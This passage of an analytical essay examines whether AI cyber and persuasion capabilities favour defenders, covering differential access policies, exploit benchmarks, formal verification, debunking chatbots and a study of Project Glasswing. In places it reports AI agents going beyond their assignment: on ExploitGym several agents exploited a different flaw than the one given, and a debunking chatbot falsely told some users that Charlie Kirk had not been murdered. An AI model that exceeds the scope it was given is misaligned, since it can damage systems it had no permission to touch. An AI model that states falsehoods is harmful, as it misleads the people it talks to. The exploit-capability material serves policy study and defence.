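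Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies in *Differential technology development* (2022). Their precedent is climate policy, which has promoted low-emission technologies. They want to delay technologies that increase risk and advance three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as a filter on a chatbot does. Defensive technologies protect people without modifying it, as software that installs patches sooner would. Substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk, which roughly describes Moonshot's aim of a good coding model with less hacking skill. A later, peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), adds that halting a risky technology may sometimes be better than delaying it.

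None of this works unless someone can foresee what a technology will do and speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, is less sure that people can tell in advance which technologies will favor defense. A missile shield may make a country more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. Bostrom's own paper listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen advises keeping the idea but having independent evaluators regularly reconsider which technologies count as defensive. AI models may need this more often than most technologies. A funder who had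 backed Claude Opus 4.6 as a defensive model would have had to reconsider a month later, when Mythos Preview appeared.

### Buterin's d/acc

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he recommends building technologies that make defense easier, with the political condition that they not give more power to central authorities.

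Buterin's main illustration is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Most people rely on air filters and ventilation, pocket testers detect the virus in a single breath, and anyone with ordinary medical equipment can make a vaccine from openly published instructions. The outbreak ends within two months, although only about 60 percent of people follow the basic precautions. These defenses don't depend on keeping air filters away from bad people, because a filter is of little use for spreading disease. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

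A flaw-finding model meets this standard only if it helps defenders more than attackers when both have it. If it favors defenders only while a company keeps it from attackers, safety depends on the company, and Buterin warns that "the center is often itself the source of risk". The third view therefore contains a disagreement over whether to rely on a technology's design, as Buterin does, or on whoever controls access, as programs like Project Glasswing do.

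One criticism of Buterin's original proposal is that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, there may not be time to build all these defenses, so someone also has to slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this especially compelling. He would start with legal liability for people who use AI and companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He would also consider holding equipment owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

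If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week, so any one of the three could trigger the pause by refusing to sign. This would be a very powerful central control, but he accepts it partly because the bodies couldn't approve one machine without approving them all, which would make it hard to use selectively.

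### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, relies on AI developers to provide differential access, which the institute defines as shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. The institute objects that developers usually ask how people could misuse a capability but don't systematically ask whether important defenders could use it safely. It proposes three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities.

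| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promote Access | Lower risk, such as those that open models already have | Potentially everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium risk | Vetted users, some with more access than others | Complex to run, and may slow down legitimate defenders |
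| Deny by Default | Highest risk, such as those that would let minor criminals attack like a state | A few defenders, under close monitoring | Most defenders go without |

A developer would first test the model. The institute suggests scoring it on the 0-to-6 scale used by Britain's AI Security Institute, where 4 is the skill of a human expert and 6 is that of a well-resourced state. The model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer would then consider how securely each possible user could handle the model, and how much other people depend on that user.

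Under Manage Access, for example, the maker of a major operating system might get the model with almost no safeguards. A smaller security company might be able to use it to build an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else would get a version that blocks dual-use cyber requests.

Some defenders should benefit even under Deny by Default. In one scheme, a government or other operator keeps the model to itself and uses it to test other organizations' defenses. Without using the model itself, a water company could learn how a state might break into its systems.

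The institute insists on this because restrictions can't fully stop an adversary, who may steal the model, build an equivalent or use a slightly less capable open model. If defenders have had no access in the meantime, they will face attacks they haven't prepared for, a danger the institute calls an "offensive overhang". Differential access therefore gives defenders a temporary head start, and its value depends on how much they can fix before it runs out.

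*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, concludes that the advantage from AI cyber tools is "not predetermined" and that decisions about research and deployment can shape it. The report recommends that governments fund AI research that favors defense and clarify developers' liability for cyber harms. But it also gives several reasons to expect that AI will favor attackers if nobody intervenes.

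The cost of running the best models can favor attackers. Suppose a thorough check costs $100 per program. A company with 20,000 programs would pay $2 million to check them all, while an attacker could check 50 of them for $5,000 and might need only one flaw. Developers could offset some of this difference by giving defenders cheap or free use of the models. Defenders' greater need for reliability is harder to offset. A defender's agent that breaks a hospital's network has failed badly, while an attacker may not care what breaks.

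CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, thinks people can predict AI's effects on cyber security and "perhaps" control them to some extent. Defenders could gain more than attackers because they can delay and obstruct intruders. This depends on AI reliably doing the work that now overwhelms defenders, and on defenders keeping up as new flaws are found faster. CSET also considers decisions made outside the AI companies. For instance, a power company that removes its manual controls when it installs an AI system may be less able to keep operating during an attack, regardless of who has access to the best models.

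### Users, outputs and skills

AI companies have since put versions of differential access into practice, and they differ in what they try to separate.

Anthropic limits both who can use each version of its model and what the public version will produce. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced on November 9, 2026, share one underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, and Fable, the public version, has stronger safeguards. Organizations that do cyber security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An engineer at a small firm can use Fable to write payroll software, but its safeguards are supposed to stop the engineer from building an exploit with it.

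Each separation can fail in its own way. Anthropic may reject an honest applicant for Mythos, or accept one whose password a thief then steals. The institute expects attackers to go after defenders with special access for this reason. Fable's safeguards have to judge requests, and an engineer and a thief may type the same one. (A truth constraint on a persuasive model would also separate outputs, by whether they are accurate.)

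OpenAI took a similar approach in September 2026, when it was preparing to release its Astra model broadly but reserved the full cyber capabilities for a limited group of testers (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI considered Astra considerably more capable at cyber tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026).

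On November 5 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that finds exploitable vulnerabilities and develops fixes. Security teams apply through a program called Daybreak. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. That is a narrower start than OpenAI planned for its April program, and it fits the institute's advice to be stricter with more powerful models. However, OpenAI says it is also expanding access to trusted defenders.

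OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds a control that applies after OpenAI approves a customer. The model is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, meaning the systems they have permission to test. A bank might let a tester attack its website but not its payment system, and an agent that moved from one to the other could do unintended damage. This training should reduce such accidents. It does less to stop a dishonest customer, who could falsely claim to have permission, so OpenAI still has to vet customers and look for misuse.

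Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on the hacking test by 9.5 points. Even that reduction may not last after release. The institute warns that other developers can greatly increase a model's cyber capability through further training or better tools, for a fraction of what the model cost to build.

Removing a skill from a model doesn't favor defenders by itself, because a bank's engineers and a thief who download K3.1 Pro get the same weaker tool. The change may even hurt the thief less, since someone with a thousand possible victims can tolerate frequent failures, while the engineers want to find every flaw in one bank. Moonshot's choice helps defenders if they can get a stronger model elsewhere and the thief can't. An American bank might get one from Anthropic or OpenAI, but a Chinese bank probably couldn't, judging by the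 companies that Glasswing left out.

### Defenders left without access

When an AI company says its models will help defend "us", it isn't obvious who that includes. Apple and Google, which already had some of the best security teams in the world, were among the first to get Mythos Preview. The institute acknowledges that strict limits on access could widen the gap between such companies and the water utilities, schools and clinics that attackers often target and that struggle to afford even basic protection.

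Some of the people left out, such as independent researchers who look for flaws in open-source software, could make good use of a stronger model. The institute proposes letting large numbers of these researchers build exploits under supervision. This would require more vetting and monitoring, but a developer could do it.

Many organizations couldn't make much use of access even if they had it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations". They depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any cyber security training in the past year.

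Murphy and Stone blame incentives as well as carelessness. A firm that attackers are unlikely to bother with saves money by spending little on security, and if thieves do steal its customers' data, the customers suffer much of the harm. Like Zhuo and colleagues, they expect AI to make such firms worth attacking, but they think most of these firms will spend more only after an attack has hurt them. They also expect AI to help attackers develop exploits faster, so even today's best defenders may patch too slowly.

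Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that more investment by both sides tends to help attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high. A defender who has barely looked for flaws has probably missed the one an attacker finds, but with enough searching might find them all. In practice, software keeps changing, so the search is never complete. The same model could therefore help Google more than Google's attackers, but help a school's attackers more than the school. This weakens the claim that developers can shape the balance by choosing who gets a model, because giving the school a free account wouldn't change the result unless someone there had time to use it.

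The best answer is that the school doesn't need an account if its suppliers have one. When Glasswing participants fix a flaw in a browser or an operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits. The institute would give priority to software makers and security companies because their work protects many others in this way. Murphy and Stone agree that some of the large companies' spending also protects their customers.

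But the protection doesn't extend to software that nobody upstream maintains, such as the dental clinic's custom booking system, or to businesses that don't install updates. Attackers can also learn from a published patch that older versions have a flaw, so a business that waits months to install it may be in more danger than before. Outside testing, as in the institute's Deny by Default scheme, would at least find the flaws in the booking system, but the clinic would still have to pay someone to fix them.

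Buterin's proposal to make owners liable for hacked equipment addresses the incentive more directly, since a clinic could no longer leave the whole cost of a break-in to others. But it covers only catastrophic harm, and most break-ins at clinics aren't catastrophic. A broader rule would cover more of them, though it would most burden organizations with little money. Most of these organizations would probably hire a security company, and their security would then depend on whether that company had access to the best models.

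## Whether defenders can do without the offensive capability

The clinic's security company would have less need for the best offensive models if it could protect the clinic in other ways, such as with a second login check, which nobody can use to attack. Other defensive jobs, like finding flaws before thieves do or talking people out of a false belief, seem to require an attacker's skill. Most of these jobs have at least one substitute that doesn't involve that skill, and researchers have tested several.

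### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A tool that could find flaws but not exploit them would suit defenders well, because anyone who stole it would still have to do most of the work of an attack. In 2025 some agents came fairly close to this. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) tested agents on 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and scored finding, exploiting and patching separately. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90 percent of the flaws but exploited only 32.5 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5 percent and exploited 57.5 percent. Other agents in the same test were about as good at exploiting flaws as at patching them.

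Agents have since become much better at exploiting software flaws. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures this skill alone, using 898 cases built from real flaws in ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the kernel, or core, of Linux. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has two hours to run code on the test machine with privileges it shouldn't have, and must retrieve a secret value to prove it succeeded. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt to check that the first one used the flaw it was given.

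Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases, or 17.5 percent, GPT-5.5 in 120, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and Mythos Preview was still adding successes when the researchers let it run for six hours, so 157 understates what it could do. But the researchers had switched off the standard protections that make flaws harder to exploit. When they repeated the successful cases with the protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of its 120.

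Those protections work without offensive skill, and they stopped about 70 percent of the best model's exploits. They may stop a smaller share of newer models' exploits. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). A different time limit could explain part of the rise since May, but probably not most of it.

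ExploitGym also shows how hard it is to separate exploiting flaws from finding them. It was meant to test exploiting, but in 69 of Mythos Preview's runs and 90 of GPT-5.5's, the agent got the secret value by finding and using a different flaw from the one it had been given. Usually it had noticed a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it decided that the original was unusable and went looking for another.

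By filtering requests, a developer can still sell a model that finds flaws but won't build exploits, as long as the filters work. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the companies' safety filters off. When turned on, OpenAI's default filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2 percent of cases, and in the rest it never got past reconnaissance.

### What an exploit tells a defender

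Searching for flaws produces a long list of reports, some of them wrong. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical severity. When Anthropic published these figures, security firms and its own staff had carefully assessed 1,752 of the serious reports and confirmed 1,587. If the rest were equally reliable, around 400 of the 4,450 unassessed reports would be false alarms, and someone would have to work out which. A working exploit shows that a flaw is real without a human investigation.

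A defender doesn't always need to go that far. An input that makes the program misbehave, like the ones ExploitGym supplies, also proves that a flaw is real, and by itself it gives nobody control of a machine. But a maintainer can't tell much from it about how serious the flaw is. One ExploitGym case began with five lines of code that crashed only a special debugging version of Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the normal version reported a harmless error. A maintainer with hundreds of reports to read could reasonably have left this one until last, yet GPT-5.4 turned it into full control of the test program. GPT-5.4 could no longer do so once the standard protections were back on, and knowing that would also help the maintainer decide how urgent the repair was.

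This kind of ranking matters because there are more flaws than maintainers can fix. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated system that finds flaws, exploits them and writes patches. One run produced patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could let a user gain privileges they weren't supposed to have. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. For now, someone still has to review each patch. If maintainers could do that as cheaply as OpenAI can write the patches, they could repair every confirmed flaw without asking which ones an attacker could use, and much of the reason for building exploits would disappear.

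Attackers could still get exploits even if defenders' tools contained none. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but hadn't yet reached users, and the model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who only repairs flaws can therefore still help attackers by publishing a fix before users receive it. The obvious remedy is to get fixes to users sooner, which takes no offensive skill.

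### Proving that a flaw is absent

Formal verification avoids the race between patch and exploit. It uses a mathematical proof to show that a program can't go wrong in some stated way, whatever input it receives. Someone first writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do. They also need a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker checks every step.

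The checker makes writing proofs an unusually safe job to give to a language model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Until recently, proofs took experts so long to write that few projects could afford them. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that specializes in this work, argues that AI could remove that obstacle.

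There is now good evidence that defenders can do without the offensive capability. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which look for crashes by trying random inputs. Over a few weeks, Claude proved for 239 of these tests that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

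A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). People don't need to read the proofs, because the checker verifies them.

The guarantee is strong but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that it covers only the code that the 239 tests reach, not everything the libraries can do. The guarantee also assumes that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. It therefore does not cover flaws that appear only when two parts of a program run at once, or faults in the processor itself.

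Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have begun formally verifying x86 programs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux from start to finish. Zellic believes it is the first such proof to be published.

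A program that never crashes can still be insecure. If a hospital's software lets any nurse open any patient's file because its designers forgot to restrict access, there is no memory error, and the software can still be proved free of crashes. To rule this out, someone has to specify who may see which file. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves properties beyond the absence of crashes for the code behind the messaging app Signal, for example that an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that people have to trust.

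A mistake in those 26,000 lines could mean that a valid proof proves the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that specification and modeling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but says that hearing a system has been verified doesn't give him much confidence, because verified systems can still have bugs.

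Verification has some offensive uses. OpenNET reports that while trying to prove the 123 libraries safe, Claude found and repaired hundreds of errors that years of fuzzing had missed, and some of them were vulnerabilities. A proof may fail because the program has a flaw, and the failed attempt helps to locate it. An attacker could run the same procedure on any open-source library and keep the results secret. But once a library has been verified, the procedure no longer finds the kinds of flaw that the proof covers. A library that has only been searched may still contain flaws that a later, better model will find.

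The method suits small components that a lot of other software depends on. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats codebases of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk choice, and calls for tools that ordinary developers could use. It also recommends other measures that work for larger codebases and deliver results sooner. Verification won't soon cover the clinic's booking system, and it doesn't stop a receptionist from giving a password to a caller. Defenders have less reason to keep a model that can break in when the libraries they protect have been verified, but they still have to look for flaws in other software.

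### A conversation or a list of facts

In persuasion, the obvious substitute for a chatbot that argues is a fact sheet, which, unlike a chatbot, can't be instructed to argue for the other side. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb et al., 2026) compared the two in the days after the first attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

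As in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's earlier study, participants described their theory and rated their belief in it before and after the conversation or reading. The analysis covered the 472 people in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment who held a conspiratorial view. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to talk with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue them out of their theory. A quarter read 15 fact-checked points about the event, with references to news reports. The other quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

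The table shows how much the debunking conversation changed each rating, in points out of 100, compared with the pet debate and with the list. An asterisk marks a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Rating | Trump, against pet debate | Trump, against list | Kirk, against pet debate | Kirk, against list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in the participant's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
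| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Belief in hidden factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

The list lowered belief in people's own theories by only about 1 point more than talking about pets did, and the true effect could be zero. The debunking conversation did clearly better on that measure in both experiments. The evidence for its advantage over the list is stronger in the Kirk experiment than in the Trump experiment. In the Trump experiment, 32 people abandoned the conversation and nobody abandoned the list, so the advantage could disappear under the most pessimistic assumptions about those who left. The Kirk results remain under the same assumptions, and the researchers had registered their main analysis in advance.

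This is evidence that a static list is a poor substitute, but it doesn't show that defenders need a system built to persuade. The conversation differed from the list in several ways at once. It lasted about seven minutes, dealt with the participant's own theory, and used a model instructed to change the person's mind. Someone who suspected a police cover-up might have found little about it in the 15 points, while the model could answer the suspicion directly. The experiments had no group that talked with a model instructed only to answer questions accurately. If such a model did as well, defenders could drop the instruction to persuade, although they would still be using a general model that someone else could instruct differently.

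There are reasons to think it would do fairly well. Earlier experiments found that relevant facts and evidence were the main reason such conversations worked. But the conversation about the shooting at Trump lowered belief about as much as the one about Kirk, even though almost nothing was known about the gunman. With few facts to offer, the model relied more on urging people not to draw conclusions yet, asking what evidence would change their minds, and pointing them to credible sources. A teacher or a good reference librarian does much the same. Costello and colleagues suggest that the theories may also have been easier to shift because they were only days old. They want future experiments to vary the model's strategy and how closely it tailors its replies.

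A list has advantages that this experiment wasn't designed to measure. A news site can show it to millions of readers, while the researchers admit that getting people to talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory is a substantial challenge. If a list does lower belief by 1 point, five to eight readers would match the effect of one conversation, and a large site could easily reach five to eight times as many people. Editors can also check a list of fifteen facts before anyone sees it, which would prevent errors like the model's false claim, in 34 of the Kirk conversations, that Kirk had not been murdered. In the week after a killing, such an error could start a new rumor.

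### Warnings in advance

Another option is prebunking, which gives people facts and arguments in advance that make a later falsehood less convincing. For instance, a school lesson could explain that rumors of a staged attack are common after political violence and that early reports are often wrong. Teaching the lesson doesn't require an AI that can argue, and outsiders can inspect it because everyone gets the same one.

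The weakness of warning people in advance is that someone has to predict the claim. Within a week of the attempt on Trump's life, half of Americans had heard that it was staged. Nobody could have prepared a rebuttal specific to that shooting, so a warning would have had to describe the general pattern. That may do little for someone who has come to believe a particular story, but it might do more for those who had heard the rumor and hadn't accepted it. Only 11 percent of Americans believed the attack was staged, so this group was the large majority of those who had heard the rumor.

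Costello and colleagues checked whether their debunking conversations worked like warnings, though they didn't test warnings directly. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on his property, and the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about it. The odds of thinking that the truth would be hidden from most people were about half as high among those who had been through the conversation as among the others. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked 872 people about an attack on a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation had made no measurable difference to what they believed about it. Those who had had the conversation scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but this difference fell to 2.3 points, and could be chance, once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

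A chatbot conversation about one event may protect some people against rumors about the next, but the evidence is mixed, and it comes from the persuasive chatbot rather than from prebunking, the proposed substitute. A fair comparison would give one group a short prebunking lesson before an event and another group a chatbot conversation after it. Prebunking also has offensive uses. A propagandist can tell followers in advance that journalists will deny a story, so that each denial seems to confirm it.

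### Detecting machine-written text

Platforms can also try to detect and remove machine-written propaganda. In 2019, even this seemed to require the offensive capability. Zellers and colleagues found that Grover, their fake news generator, could distinguish its own articles from human-written ones with 92 percent accuracy, while the best other detectors reached 73 percent. They argued that a generator leaves regularities in its text that a similar model is well suited to detect.

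*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, contradicted that conclusion within the year. OpenAI's best detector for text from its model GPT-2 used RoBERTa, a language model that analyzes text but isn't built to write it. The detector was about 95 percent accurate and did better than detectors of the same size based on GPT-2 itself. A defender could therefore recognize machine-written text without using a model built to generate text.

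The detector did need examples to learn from, however, and their source mattered. Detectors trained on the output of a small version of GPT-2 did worse on text from a larger one. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the problem on a much larger scale, testing detectors on more than 6 million texts from 11 models. Unfamiliar models easily fooled the detectors, as did changes to the settings that control how a model picks its words, so a detector's high accuracy on known models is weak evidence that it will work on a new one.

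Defenders therefore need a steady supply of text from the models that propagandists use, even if the detector can't generate any. In 2019 researchers had to build Grover to get such text. Today a platform can collect samples from any commercial chatbot or open-weight model, so there is little reason to build another generator. A propagandist with a private model is harder to counter, because the only samples may be messages already in circulation, mixed with messages from real people. In that case a platform may do better to look at the accounts than at the text. Five hundred accounts that appear on the same day and post the same links look suspicious whichever model wrote their messages.

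## Evidence on who gains more in cyber security

Formal proofs and standard protections cover only some of the software in use. For the rest, defenders have to search for flaws, often with the same kinds of tools that attackers use. Better tools don't help both sides equally, and the side that gains more can change as the tools improve.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled attackers and defenders searching the same software. As an illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with chance a, and defenders find and fix each one in time with chance d. If the two searches are independent, the average number of flaws that attackers can use is

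100 × a × (1 − d)

The table shows what happens when both sides have the same chance.

| Chance for each side | Flaws attackers find | Of those, flaws defenders fix | Flaws still usable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |

Better tools for finding flaws help attackers at first and defenders later. When each side finds only a tenth of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly everything they find, but when each side finds nine tenths, defenders have fixed most of what attackers find.

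Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An invader can concentrate on a gap if the defending army is too small to hold the whole border, but a large enough army leaves no gaps. One of their examples is the Maginot Line. These French fortifications stopped short of the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

They also point out that a fixed ratio, like the three-to-one rule for land warfare, can't describe a balance that changes with the level of effort. If defenders have fixed 50 of 100 flaws, attackers must find 2 to get one usable flaw on average. They must find 10 if defenders have fixed 90, and all 100 if defenders have fixed 99. The last few repairs therefore add much more to the attackers' work than the first few.

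The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but people who use the same AI system may well find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would help defenders. If both sides in the middle row found the same 50 flaws, and defenders fixed them in time, attackers could use none of them. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but a company that updates its software every month keeps adding them. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. In the long run, they expected it to favor defenders decisively if tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

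The two chances also don't have to rise together. If attackers adopt a much better tool and defenders don't, so that a is 0.9 and d is still 0.1, 81 flaws stay usable. Murphy and Stone stress that more spending favors defense only if companies actually spend the money.

### One flaw may be enough

The drop from 25 usable flaws to 9 might make no difference to whether the thief succeeds, because a thief may need only one way in. When both chances are 0.9, the chance that at least one of the 100 flaws stays usable is above 99.9 percent. Even when both are 0.99, it is 63 percent.

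It does make a difference if a break-in requires combining several flaws, or if other protections stop most exploits. The standard protections in the ExploitGym tests stopped about 70 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's exploits. If they stopped the same share here, fewer than three of the nine flaws would give an attacker a way in.

Defenders can also limit the damage after a break-in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a game in which a defender chooses how much to spend and an attacker then responds. It compares a defender who can spend more only on finding flaws with one who can also spend on faster response. When attacks are very cheap, the second defender should put all the extra money into response. In the model's units, this cuts the expected time that attackers control the system from 0.79 to 0.30, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to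 4.10. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the comparison shows that the best defense against cheap attacks may not be a better tool for finding flaws.

### What Project Glasswing changed

Project Glasswing gave defenders a better tool before attackers had it. In the example's terms, d could rise while a stayed roughly the same. Mosk used public records of software flaws to measure the effect.

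The study follows 13 organizations that received Claude Mythos Preview to check their own and open-source software. Twelve were launch partners in April 2026: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. IBM joined in May. Some of them had used the model for several weeks before the launch.

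Mosk compared the change at the 13 organizations with the change at firms that couldn't get the model. A simple count before and after the launch could mislead because other AI tools were improving at the same time. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded throughout. These firms had other AI tools, so the study estimates what Mythos Preview added to those tools, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. A second group was 26 large firms from other countries. Mosk used their figures only up to May because some of them may have gained access when the program expanded in June.

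The average Glasswing organization disclosed about 29 flaws a month before the launch. Disclosures then rose by about 120 percent, or 36 more a month, relative to the Chinese firms. They rose by only about 40 percent relative to the 26 other firms, and the evidence for that increase is weaker. However, that comparison ends in May, before Glasswing disclosures reached their highest level.

The organizations disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws as before, so the increase was not limited to minor ones. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, increased about as much as those that a crash reveals. The organizations' own teams accounted for about 32 disclosed flaws a month at the average organization, up from 4. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it also fell, from 75 days to 22, so the organizations were not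 simply publishing old reports.

Mosk also looked for signs that the extra work had slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers, records when it reports each flaw and when the maker fixes it. Glasswing organizations fixed these flaws at least as quickly after the launch as before. Debian, Red Hat and other Linux distributors also passed on fixes for Glasswing flaws as fast as before, with a median of one day.

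Some of the benefit may have reached software whose makers didn't have the model. Independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing organizations' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They seem to have moved to code where they faced less competition from the model, although their work on Glasswing code may already have been declining.

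### Fewer attacks or more flaws

Since attackers can learn from disclosed flaws too, Mosk also checked two catalogs of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing organizations' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The chance that a disclosed flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers were already using it before disclosure, fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms and by about 60 percent relative to the 26 others.

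The number of exploited flaws disclosed by the Glasswing organizations didn't change relative to the 26 other firms, so these results are not a clear win for defenders. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing organizations together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

The organizations disclosed many more flaws, so the share that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit stays the same. Suppose attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, or 1.4 percent. If disclosures then rise to 2,200 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.6 percent, but nobody has avoided an attack. Mosk calls this dilution. The study also covers only 13 organizations with access, so its estimates may be less precise than they look. Mosk considers the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established".

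A reduction in attacks may take longer to show up. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The Glasswing organizations together have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect within half a year. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks on these organizations' software, but not a moderate change in either direction.

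The better-supported finding is that disclosures more than doubled without a matching rise in exploitation. This is reassuring because attackers also had more exploit code available. Relative to the 26 other firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Much of that code comes from researchers who publish demonstrations, and attackers may not have had the time or the need to use more of it.

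Mosk can count only flaws that someone has disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 additional disclosures a month. If the partners are finding flaws much faster than they can fix them, the backlog won't appear in the public record.

Anthropic also chose some of the largest software makers in the world to receive the model, while the Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Attacks on the Chinese firms' products take longer to come to light, a median of 175 days after disclosure, so a comparison over one or three months misses many of them. The records show when a company published a fix but not whether a hospital installed it.

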